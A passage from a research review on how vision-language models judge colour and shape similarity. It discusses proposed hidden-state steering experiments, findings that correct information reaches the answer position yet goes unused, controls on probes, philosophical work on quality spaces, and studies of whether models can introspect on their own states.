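No published study seems to have moved one input's hidden state gradually towards another's in a VLM and measured how often the model answers "same". A researcher could show the model two greens in separate pictures, keep both pictures fixed, and edit only the tokens of the second square:

h(t) = h_B + t × (h_A − h_B)

At t = 0 the second square keeps its own state, and at t = 1 it has the first square's state. If the model behaved like the noisy observer in the section on thresholds, with the greens 1.4 apart and a criterion of 1.0, it would answer "same" 29% of the time at t = 0, 47% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5, 79% at 0.75 and 84% at 1.

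The last step would prove little if the researcher replaced all of the second picture's tokens as they entered the language model, because the model would then receive the same input as for two copies of the first picture. Changing only the colour component, using Savietto and colleagues' vectors, or editing a later layer would be more informative. The edits would also have to be much smaller than theirs. Their formula moves a token by √(2 − 2 × cosine) times the size of its colour component. This multiplier is 1.41 for two colours whose vectors are at right angles, but only 0.28 for two greens whose vectors have a cosine of 0.96.

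Edits of the same length in random directions would provide a baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the line between the two greens. If the greens are 1 apart, an edit of length 0.5 towards the first green halves the distance, while a random edit of that length increases it to about 1.12. Random edits should therefore lower the rate of "same" answers or leave it unchanged. If they raise it as much as the targeted edits do, disruption probably makes the model default to "same".

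Random directions may be too easy a baseline, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, also used differences between the states of randomly paired texts, and the same could be done with pictures. They found that edits have little effect on later layers until they reach a certain size. A flat stretch at the start of the curve could therefore come from this general resistance rather than from the criterion for "same".

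Other controls would test whether the edit changes the comparison or just favours a word. If it changes the comparison, moving one of two identical greens away from the other should lower the rate of "same", while moving both together should have little effect. Another control is to change which response means "same". *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) did this for judgements of whether something was correct. An edit fitted to "yes" and "no" shifted the score for "correct" by 2.39 per unit of strength. The shift was 1.30 when the answers were A and B, and 0.46 when the letters swapped meanings. Random directions had almost no effect. Part of the effect therefore carried over to new labels, but its size depended heavily on the labels used.

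The path between the colours matters too. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's states from one day of the week to another in 50 steps. The answers passed through the intermediate days in order when the path curved through those days' states, but jumped between days that were not neighbours when the path was straight. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that straight-line steering pushed a model's predictions away from their natural pattern. If hues lie on a perfect circle, a straight line between two colours 10 degrees apart departs from the circle by only 0.4% of its radius, but a line between opposite colours passes through the centre. A straight path should therefore be adequate between two close greens, while a green and a purple would need a curved one.

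The layer and strength of the edit can also change the result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered concepts such as "Paris" in language models and found that the effect rose with strength, peaked, and then fell as the edits damaged the output. They recommend measuring strength relative to the size of the hidden state, and choosing the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. For colours, this would mean choosing them on blues, for example, before testing on greens.

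If the model answered "same" more often only when edits brought the greens together, and all the controls came out as expected, that would show its judgement depends on the edited states. A flat curve would be harder to interpret. The model might not use that colour component when it compares squares, or it might have copied the colour to other tokens before the edited layer, as the failure of Lepori and colleagues' later edits suggests. Repeating the edit at every layer, and on all the image tokens, would help distinguish these explanations.

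## When the answer misses what the network encodes

A flat curve in the experiment on two greens would not be very surprising, because VLMs often answer comparison questions wrongly even when the right answer can be read from their hidden states. Language models do this too. Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations that were encoded in order in their hidden states. But some of what a model encodes does affect its answers, since steering along colour directions changed the colours that VLMs named. To interpret a wrong "same", we therefore need to know where the information was lost between the image encoder and the answer.

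### Encoders that outperform their own models

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested image encoders with and without a language model attached. It used VLMs trained without changing the encoder's weights, so each VLM received exactly the information that the encoder produced on its own.

In three of the six tasks, the researchers marked a point in one picture and asked which of four points in a second picture matched it. To get an answer from the encoder alone, they picked the option whose image patch had the highest cosine similarity to the marked patch. This readout requires no training, so it cannot have learned the task from examples. The table shows the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

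| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of two objects of one kind | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Same point in two pictures of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Nearer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
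| Odd object out | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Only the fourth task needed a trained readout. The VLM scored at most about 8 points higher with the real picture than with a blank one, and it chose the answer letters in similar proportions either way. Much of its behaviour apparently came from biases in the language model unrelated to the picture.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurred. Readouts from the image tokens generally kept working through the language model's layers, so those layers had not destroyed the information. Adding trainable tokens to the prompt helped little. When the researchers trained different parts of the VLM on 5,000 examples of each task, training the language model usually helped more than training the encoder or the layer connecting them. In the first task, about a third of the original VLM's answer letters would have had to change to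 match the proportions of the correct answers. This fell to 8% after training the language model, but was near 39% after training either of the other parts.

When tested alone, DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best at any of them. Ranking the encoders by their VLMs' answers would therefore have given the wrong order.

### Correct image tokens behind wrong answers

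Averages like these do not show how often the network encodes the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compared what the network encodes with the model's answer to each question. The study covered three VLMs, mainly LLaVA-OneVision 7B, and read the image tokens' values. In attention, each token has a key, which affects how strongly other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The picture came before the question in the prompt, so the question could not have influenced these values.

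The language model improved on the encoder's output. When the researchers matched points on objects by finding the most similar token, they got 36.9% right using that output as it entered the language model and 46.1% using the best set of values inside the model. They chose that set from all heads and layers, which favours the second figure somewhat.

One task was an ordinary similarity judgement, in which the model had to choose which of two pictures looked more like a third.

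| Task | Both right | Only the readout right | Only the answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | 72.6% | 18.5% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Art style | 47.8% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Matching points on objects | 33.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

The model got 20.7% of the visual similarity questions wrong, and the readout was right on about nine tenths of these. Some of those right answers were probably lucky, because guessing between two options is right half the time. If the readout either recovered the answer from the network or guessed, it recovered the answer for roughly 79% of the wrong similarity judgements and 44% of the wrong art-style judgements. This rough estimate suggests that a wrong similarity judgement from this kind of model is usually poor evidence that the information is missing. The readout also failed on most of the matching-point questions that the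 model got wrong, but its task there was probably harder, because it searched the whole second picture instead of choosing among a few points.

Other work also locates the problem after the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested judgements of how steeply a textured surface slants, and its probes of four VLMs placed the failure at the interface between vision and language. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved the answers of several families of VLMs without further training by highlighting the image regions that their deep layers had picked out as evidence.

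### Three matching tasks and four readouts

"After the encoder" still covers the whole language model. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang tried to find the step at which six open VLMs lose a match between two pictures. Each question marks a reference in the first picture and offers four candidates, A to D, in the second. There are three tasks:

- **Exact copies:** the reference is a shape, either a random squiggle or a familiar outline. Both pictures contain the same four shapes in different positions, so every option has a copy in the first picture and the model has to find the copy of the marked one.
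- **Same-scene points:** the two pictures show one scene, and the right option is the same physical point as the reference.
- **Semantic points:** the pictures show different objects of one kind, and the right option is the corresponding part.

Zhang compared four measurements. The first is the model's answer, the letter with the highest probability. The second is a calibrated answer, which corrects for the model's preferences among the letters. If a model scores the letters A to D at 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 0.9, it answers A. But if it scores A 0.6 too high on average, subtracting 0.6 lowers A to 1.4, and the answer becomes C. Calibration estimates such corrections from one set of questions and applies them to another.

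The third measurement is a probe trained on the hidden state at the answer position. The last is a region readout, which compares the image tokens at the reference with those at each of the four candidates.

The region readout has an advantage over the model because the researcher chooses which tokens it compares. The model has to find the reference and the candidates itself and then bring the result to the answer position. This advantage is decisive when the right shape is a pixel-for-pixel copy of the reference, because comparing the correct tokens then gives nearly perfect scores even at the encoder's output. A score of 100% only confirms that the two shapes are copies and is little evidence of whether the model compared them. The probe at the answer position is a fairer test because it uses only information that the model has gathered at that position. Zhang calls such a probe input-matched.

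The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with squiggles as the exact copies. Some entries are calculated from differences that Zhang reports.

| Measurement | Exact copies | Same-scene points | Semantic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 41% | 77% | 44% |
| Calibrated answer | 43% | 78% | 46% |
| Probe at the answer position | 64% | 80% | 43% |
| Region readout | 100% | 86% | 60% |

### Two points of failure

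With exact copies, the probe beats the calibrated answer by 21 points. The network has compared the squiggles, and the result has reached the answer position, but the model often gives a letter that doesn't match that result. The gap is 15 to 25 points in every model except the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, where it is 6.

The same problem appears in a different form with familiar shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape, and when given a name it always found the right letter. Doing these two steps in sequence would have given it about 82% correct answers, but it got only 63%. Evidently, a model that can perform each step separately won't necessarily combine them.

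For semantic points, the probe at the answer position is no more accurate than the model's answer, so that position holds no correct result that the answer leaves out. The image tokens encode the match, but the comparison is too weak for the result to reach the answer position. Same-scene points fall between the two cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B gets most of them right.

Some of the evidence that the model does not use the probe's signal comes from editing the model's internal state. Deleting or amplifying the signal had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, and Zhang found the same in InternVL3.5-8B. Pushing the state towards an answer the probe had not predicted changed at most 1.6% of answers, no more than random pushes did.

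An edit can also fail because changes at that layer no longer affect the answer. To check this, Zhang pushed the state in the direction that directly favours a different letter. This switched 3% to 4% of the answers about exact copies and 10% to 19% of those about same-scene points. Random pushes switched at most 0.4% and 1.8%, respectively. Changes at that layer could therefore still affect the answer, but only weakly, especially for exact copies.

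The edits also had no effect on same-scene points, which Qwen3-VL-8B usually matches correctly, so in that task the result must reach the output by some route that the probe did not find. The edits therefore show that the answer does not depend on the probe's directions, but the model may still use the comparison in some other way. The 21-point gap is better evidence that the model fails to use a result it has computed, though how that result gets lost is still unknown.

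### The attention heads that compare

To find the comparison itself, Zhang looked for attention heads through which each shape in the second picture attends to its copy in the first. Zhang found 16 such heads in InternVL3.5-8B and 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B, which are the heads described at the start of the report.

Blocking the heads pushed the length of the hidden state outside its normal range on about half the squiggle questions in Qwen3-VL-8B, so a drop in accuracy might have reflected general damage. Zhang therefore changed only where the heads attended, which lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles to about the level of guessing. The same change lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 20 to 22 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy on same-scene points by 15 to 32 across the two models. Changing where other sets of heads attended, including sets that normally attend about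 as much to the other picture, lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

The same edits lowered accuracy on semantic points by only about 3 percentage points at most, apparently because the heads hardly distinguish the right option in that task. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the right option attended to the reference 10.4 times as strongly as the wrong options did for exact copies, 1.9 times for same-scene points and only 1.3 times for semantic points.

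The model's attention went from the wrong options to the reference partly because the reference was the only marked place in the first picture. When Zhang drew identical marks at the places that matched the wrong options, the attention from those options shifted there. In similarity judgements, a label or an outline around one item can therefore change which things the model compares, even though the marking has no bearing on how alike they are.

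Training can improve the comparison. Zhang trained only the parts of these heads that determine where they attend, about 0.02% of the model's weights, on 2,000 questions about semantic points. Accuracy rose from 43% to 71% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35% to 61% in InternVL3.5-8B. The models also got better at same-scene points, which they had not been trained on, but InternVL's accuracy on squiggles fell from 53% to 37%.

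These gains are weaker evidence than they appear that the particular heads matter. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers gave 68% and 58%, so choosing the comparison heads added only 4 and 2 points. Training small additions to every layer worked best, giving 79% and 73%.

In a more convincing experiment, Zhang took the attention patterns of the comparison heads from a model trained in all layers and inserted them into the original model. This alone recovered 35% to 51% of the improvement in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B, while patterns from random heads recovered almost none. Training that could change any layer had therefore changed how these heads attend, and this change accounts for a substantial part of the improvement. Putting the original patterns back into the trained models removed much less of the improvement, so other changes contribute too.

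### Whether missing names explain the gap

Shahgir and colleagues attribute the gap to missing names, but Zhang disputes this. Shahgir and colleagues' figures for familiar shapes and squiggles help show where the two studies differ. The readout used by Shahgir's team, like the region readout above, compares tokens at points the researchers located in advance.

| Model and shapes | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout |
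|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, familiar | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, familiar | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Shahgir and colleagues subtract the better of the model's two scores, with and without written reasoning, from the readout's score. For Qwen3-VL-2B, this gives a gap of 45 points for squiggles and 3 for familiar shapes. If we use only the direct answers, the gaps are 45 and 46 points. In this model, the whole difference between squiggles and familiar shapes therefore comes from written reasoning, which lets the model name a shape, such as a star, in both pictures and match the words. Reasoning cannot help in that way with squiggles, and it made the larger model's answers much worse because the descriptions that model wrote were often wrong.

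Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers do show a larger gap for squiggles, at 29 points compared with almost none for familiar shapes. This is harder to interpret because its answers about familiar shapes were nearly perfect, which left little room for a gap. In Zhang's version, the same model was far from perfect on these, and the probe at the answer position beat the calibrated answer by 19 points for familiar shapes and 21 for squiggles. The two studies used different answer formats, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

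Shahgir and colleagues have stronger evidence that names can change how a model matches things. They taught Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary name for each squiggle, in exercises that did not involve matching shapes across pictures. Its matching accuracy rose from 29% to 63% with random strings of characters, 70% with people's names and 86% with ordinary nouns such as "anchor". Gemma3-4B also improved, but did best with random strings.

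They also used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state in the middle of the network into the word it would produce if it were the final state. In Gemma3-12B, a token from a picture of a star gave words such as "triangle" and "pointed" before it gave "star". Tokens from different familiar shapes produced more distinct words than tokens from different squiggles. Comparing shapes by name would therefore be easier for familiar shapes than for squiggles.

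However, models don't need names to match shapes. Shahgir and colleagues trained the same two small models directly on 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles. The models then matched new squiggles of similar complexity correctly 98.7% of the time, and also did well on small mazes, which they had never trained on. They cannot have memorised names for those mazes, so they had probably learned to compare the shapes themselves.

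Tests on real photographs give the naming account some further support. Qwen3-VL-8B's better answer fell 3 points short of the readout for object parts with common names, such as a bicycle pedal, and 14 points short for parts without such names. With direct answers, the gaps were 15 and 21 points. Names help a model to answer, especially when it reasons in text, but they do not explain why it fails to use a match that has already reached the answer position.

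### Identical characters judged different

Qiu and colleagues showed models two identical pictures of a handwritten character and asked whether the characters were the same. An encoder that processes each picture separately must give identical pictures the same output, apart from rounding, so no probe is needed to establish that its representations match. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "No" for 37% of the identical pairs from a collection of 50 scripts, many of them rare. It made no such mistakes with printed English letters. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged at least 99% of the identical pairs in every script collection to be the same.

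Familiarity mattered in the other tests as well. When one picture showed the character at a smaller size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 71% of matching pairs in Greek but only 4% in Braille. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised 55% of rotated photographs of objects and 15% of rotated sketches. The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2, which recognised 99% of the photographs and 85% of the sketches.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models use semantic labels as a shortcut. The results fit that explanation, but a familiar script has familiar shapes as well as familiar names, so the shapes could also explain the results. The experiment with arbitrary names better separates the effect of names from the effect of shapes.

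The study also shows that a model can answer "Yes" more often without comparing characters better. When Qiu and colleagues added a picture of one character in four orientations to the prompt, Qwen3-VL-30B went from accepting 2% of rotated Malayalam characters to accepting 87%. But it also accepted 77% of the pairs of different characters, up from none. Most of the apparent improvement came from a looser criterion for answering "Yes". GPT-5.2 did become better at telling rotated characters from different ones after two worked examples. It accepted 85% of rotated characters, up from 34%, while its wrong acceptances rose only from 6% to 9%, which raises d′ from about 1.1 to 2.4. The test used only 47 characters, so these figures are approximate.

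### Whether the probe does the work

A powerful probe may find information that the network doesn't use, or even work out the answer itself. A gap between the probe's result and the network's answer would then reflect the probe rather than the network. Several controls address different versions of this concern.

The simplest check is to retrain the probe after shuffling the correct answers. The retrained probe should do no better than guessing on new questions, and any higher score must come from how the researcher built or selected it. Zhang accepted a trained region probe only if it beat its shuffled version by at least 5 points.

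A model may have the answer but prefer certain letters, and calibration corrects for this. It closed the gap for Qwen3-VL-2B on familiar shapes, where Zhang would otherwise have mistaken a letter bias for a hidden comparison. But it hardly reduced the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Blank images test whether a readout depends on the pictures at all. When Zhang replaced both pictures with grey, the answer-position probes for real photographs scored at most 31.5%, not far above guessing. The region readout failed a version of this test, scoring 78% on same-scene points in InternVL3.5-8B when everything except the drawn markers was grey, compared with 80% on the full pictures. Zhang therefore compared the region readout with the probe on pictures without markers.

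Comparing tasks also tests whether the probe's extra flexibility produced the gap. If it did, a gap should appear whenever Zhang used the same kind of probe. But on same-scene and semantic points, the probe beat the calibrated answer by at most 2.6 points and sometimes did worse.

Probes do not always find hidden visual information. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave VLMs shapes described in code and found no more visual structure in their hidden states than in those of comparable text-only models, although both kinds of model had more than a randomly initialised network.

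These controls make it reasonable to believe that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. The sceptic's objection therefore counts only against the claim that the model knows the answer in some fuller sense. A wrong "same" still doesn't show that the internal states are identical, because a probe could not recover a difference between identical states.

### What to conclude from a wrong "same"

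If a model answers that two different green squares are the same color, we learn that the difference did not determine its answer to that prompt. If it answers that two identical green squares are different, the error is easier to interpret in one respect. When the encoder processes the squares as separate, identical pictures, the error cannot come from a difference in the encoder's output.

The possible causes of a wrong "same" predict different results when a researcher opens the network:

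| Tokens at the squares | Answer position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical at the encoder's output | No difference between the greens | The encoder has discarded the difference |
| Distinguish the greens | Probe cannot tell same from different pairs | The model has compared the greens weakly or not at all |
| Distinguish the greens | Probe succeeds, calibrated answer fails | The model has a result but does not use it |
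| Distinguish the greens | Probe and calibrated answer both succeed | The original answer reflected a bias or a strict criterion |

A failed probe is less informative than a successful one, because the difference could be present in a form the probe cannot detect. Researchers can also test for the difference by training only the language model and leaving the encoder unchanged. If the full model then learns to separate new pairs of greens, the encoder must have preserved the difference all along. But training changes the model, so this success does not show whether the original model ever compared the two greens.

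An outside researcher studying a closed model can only vary the question and the task. One reliable success is enough to show that the model distinguishes the greens. Repeated failure makes it more plausible that the model represents them identically, but doesn't establish it, because Qwen3-VL-8B failed on most of the squiggles that its encoder represented well.

The size of the gap for colours is unknown. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about shapes and points, put to open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Matching two plain coloured squares may be easier than finding one squiggle among four. However, Qiu and colleagues' results for identical characters show how much models can differ even on a very simple comparison.

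## Whether a similarity judgement reports the system's own states

If editing a model's hidden states changes its answer from "different" to "same", the answer depends on those states, but it may still be only about the two squares. Similarly, the number on a bathroom scale depends on how far a spring inside has moved, but it gives a person's weight. If the spring is worn, the number is an incorrect weight rather than a correct report on the spring.

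"These two images are alike" makes a claim about the images, while "they look alike to me" apparently makes one about the speaker. A model that learned from human writing can produce either sentence, and people often use the second just to sound less sure of the first, so the wording is weak evidence that a model is reporting its own states. The two claims clearly differ only when the images are alike and the model's states for them are not, or the reverse. If a researcher edits a model's hidden states for a green square and a purple one until the states nearly match, the states are alike even though the squares are not.

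A similarity judgement's dependence on hidden states does not show that it reports them either, because everything a language model writes depends on its hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels the sentiment of a text. The model uses its hidden states to do so, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them, since an introspective report has to be about the states it depends on.

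### Discrimination or reported similarity

Philosophers of mind face a version of this problem when they try to map people's experiences in a quality space. Each location in the space stands for a mental quality, such as the way a particular green looks, and nearby locations stand for similar qualities. Philosophers disagree about which judgements should determine the map.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues for studying mental qualities through judgements that tell physical stimuli apart. A person can distinguish two stimuli only if the stimuli produce different mental qualities, so a map of the stimuli that someone can just distinguish is also a map of that person's mental qualities. How similar two qualities are depends on the number of just noticeable differences between the stimuli, so the observer never has to rate similarity. For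 example, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 needs 12 or 13 just noticeable steps to get from a brightness of 10 to 100, but only three or four to get from 100 to 190. Both pairs differ by 90 units, but the first pair is much less alike.

Rosenthal's main objection to using introspection is that nobody can check it without relying on discrimination. A researcher can show someone the same green twice and know that it is the same green, but can't reliably produce the same mental quality twice, because the green may look slightly different the second time. Apart from the person's own report, the only evidence about which quality occurred is what the person can discriminate.

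There is also evidence that introspection is less reliable. Rosenthal cites two colour-matching studies in which people were slower and less accurate when they matched how colours looked to them than when they matched the colours of the objects. Diana Raffman reports work in which people judged slightly different colours to be identical but still registered the difference in a matching task. The accuracy finding poses a small problem for Rosenthal, because scoring a match of appearances requires some standard for how things looked to the person. The speed finding and the work Raffman reports do not have this problem.

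Rosenthal still treats sincere introspective reports as the best evidence of how things seem to a person, even if the reports are wrong about the quality that produced the impression.

The philosopher Austen Clark proposes building the map from similarities among the qualities themselves, without mentioning stimuli. He objects to measuring similarity by counting just-noticeable differences because they vary in size. Rosenthal replies that every other measure has worse problems. For example, orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is hard to say whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

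Most researchers use reported similarity anyway, with some success. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, review studies that use RSA to compare people's reports with brain activity. This comparison can reveal things that decoding alone does not. Researchers can decode colours from activity in the visual areas V1 and V4, but only the activity patterns in V4 are arranged in a way that matches people's reports of how similar the colours are. Fleming and Shea take this to suggest that V4, but not V1, contributes to colour experience.

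Fleming and Shea ask how a brain could compute such a space. On a modest view, a person experiences similarities only among colours that are present. On a stronger view, the way a single green looks depends on the whole range of colours the person could see. Theories on which sensory areas alone produce experience can accommodate both views. The stronger view is harder to reconcile with theories on which another part of the brain has to represent the sensory content again, because that part would need to reproduce the whole arrangement. Fleming and Shea propose using brain stimulation or training to alter part of the activity space and testing which experiences change.

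Subjective similarity has been defined as a relation between experiences rather than objects, but the standard method for studying it asks people about the objects. If someone says that two greens are alike, the researcher infers that the person's experiences of them are alike. Researchers can treat a model's answers the same way. A judgement about two squares can be evidence of how the model represents them even if it is not a report on those representations.

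Rosenthal's objection is weaker for AI systems because researchers can record a network's hidden states. If a model's output describes its states for two greens as alike, researchers can check that claim against the recorded states, using a definition of "alike" fixed in advance. The claim may still be unreliable.

### Human-like judgements from text

A model's answer may also come from knowledge of what people say about similarity. The GPT-4 colour ratings described at the start of the report come from a study that first appeared as a preprint in February 2023. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate pairs of stimuli that the prompts described in text. Colours, for instance, appeared as hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The researchers collected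 ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with people's ratings. These are the main results:

| Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people's ratings had a split-half reliability of only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

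The models cannot have memorised the human ratings for pitch and consonants, because the researchers collected these themselves. They also shifted each pitch by a tenth of a semitone, so it no longer matched a standard note in a lookup table, and GPT-4's correlation stayed high at 0.95. But a model can learn music theory without having seen the ratings. Notes an octave apart have a frequency ratio of two to one, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves in explaining its ratings for 10 of 13 such pairs.

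Marjieh and colleagues presented colours to GPT-4 in different forms. Its similarity ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.84 when it received hex codes, 0.79 with colour names and 0.77 with pictures of the colours. When they replaced each colour with words that people associated with it, the correlation was still 0.53. GPT-4 could also process images, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colours than for pitch or taste. GPT-4 therefore didn't need to see the colours to give human-like ratings, and seeing them didn't make its ratings more human-like.

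The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. A colour circle from a text-trained model is good evidence that writing preserves the arrangement of colours and that the model can use it, but not that the model sees colours or that its hidden states for them lie on a circle. Someone blind from birth can learn from books that orange lies between red and yellow, and could draw the circle without reporting any visual experience.

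Later work of this kind has mostly aimed to predict people's ratings. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, tested whether models that accept images could replace human participants for collecting such ratings. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) had models rate how strongly people experience things through each sense, and found that larger models generally came closer to human ratings. When a model predicts human ratings well, it is harder to tell whether its answers describe its own states or people's perception.

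The difficulty remains when the model is given pictures. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 natural scenes and, separately, of 100 captions for them. They report that the two sets of judgements converge. A VLM could therefore agree well with people's judgements of the pictures by turning each scene into a caption and comparing the captions.

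The best evidence would come from cases where a model's hidden states and people's judgements differ. Savietto and colleagues found that three VLMs represent greens unusually close together. If one of these models rated greens as more alike than people do, by about the amount its hidden states predict, knowledge of human similarity judgements could not easily explain the ratings. Agreement on the common pattern is much less informative, as it is with the baseline of other models' hidden states.

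### Concept injection

To test whether a model can report on its own states, a researcher needs to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by adding known states to a Claude model. Lindsey made concept vectors from the model's hidden states, much as Savietto and colleagues did for colours, and added them while the model answered a question about itself. The method is ordinary steering, except that the model is asked about the edit.

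Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria. Applied to the claim "my states for these two greens are alike", they require the following:

- Accuracy: the states really are alike.
- Grounding: if the states were less alike, the model would describe them differently.
- Internality: the influence of the states on the description does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that reads its own earlier answer "same" and infers that its states must be alike fails this test.
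- Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that its states are alike before it says so. A direct impulse to say "alike" is not enough.

In the main experiment, the prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

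An edit might make the system more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept, such as bread, at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. The models often named the injected concept when asked what word came to mind, and could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. All the models did both well above chance, so the injection had not just made them misread the text.

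In a third experiment, Lindsey asked about internal states indirectly, by putting an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asking whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but it more often said it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the word's concept at earlier tokens. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier states as well as on the text.

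The models failed much more often than they succeeded in the main experiment. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm, so the state affected its wording even though the model did not report it. Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. The strongest models tested date from 2025, so the 20% rate is weak evidence of what current models can do.

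### Predictable labels and confused causes

Singh and colleagues replace the four criteria with two conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the report to contain information about the model's states that nobody could get from the input alone. The second, second-order computation, requires the model to have a representation about another of its representations, such as "my normal state was altered". They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually long. The rule could be very accurate without representing the hidden state as a hidden state.

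In some experiments, models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences into two groups by where the hidden states fell along some direction, showed the models labelled examples and asked them to label new sentences. The models did well, but the direction often corresponded to something visible in the sentences, such as whether they described an immoral act.

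When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before choosing the direction, the direction no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences. The new labels still described the model's hidden states, but the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always giving the more common label. In a version that used a different kind of direction, a probe given only the input embeddings (the word vectors before any layer has processed them) did at least as well as the model.

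They found the same in a study of conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims. For example, when the prompt says that the capital of France is Rome, the label describes how strongly the model's states favour each answer, Paris or Rome. A probe that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" from the prompt matched or beat the models' own predictions.

The same lesson applies to similarity judgements. A model may correctly say that its states for two greens are closer than its states for green and purple, but anyone who knew the colours could have guessed that.

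Concept injection avoids this problem because the input stays the same. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the first condition, but they question what the models detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, the trials with an altered state were also the only trials with an unusual state. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not edit its hidden states.

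Two of their open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only options were an injection or nothing. Both also classified many of the prompted trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as an option, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, with a bias towards injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models could have been detecting something odd without identifying an edit as the cause.

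This does not refute Lindsey's results on Claude, which outside researchers cannot edit. It also does not conflict with the experiment on copying a sentence, because remembering a sentence correctly is different from knowing why a concept is active. Singh and colleagues say that their results do not show that models lack introspection, and that a model might pass their three-way test without any second-order representation.

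Better evidence for the first condition comes from models that predict or describe their own choices. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which word would come fifth in their reply, without letting them reason in writing first. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But a model could succeed by working out its reply internally and picking out the fifth word. Similarly, it could predict that it would call two greens "same" just by comparing the greens.

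Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or refrigerators according to randomly chosen weights for five attributes, without stating the weights. In a separate conversation, the model's reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training it to report accurately in some domains raised the correlation to 0.74 in others. The untrained model's guesses had almost no relation to the weights.

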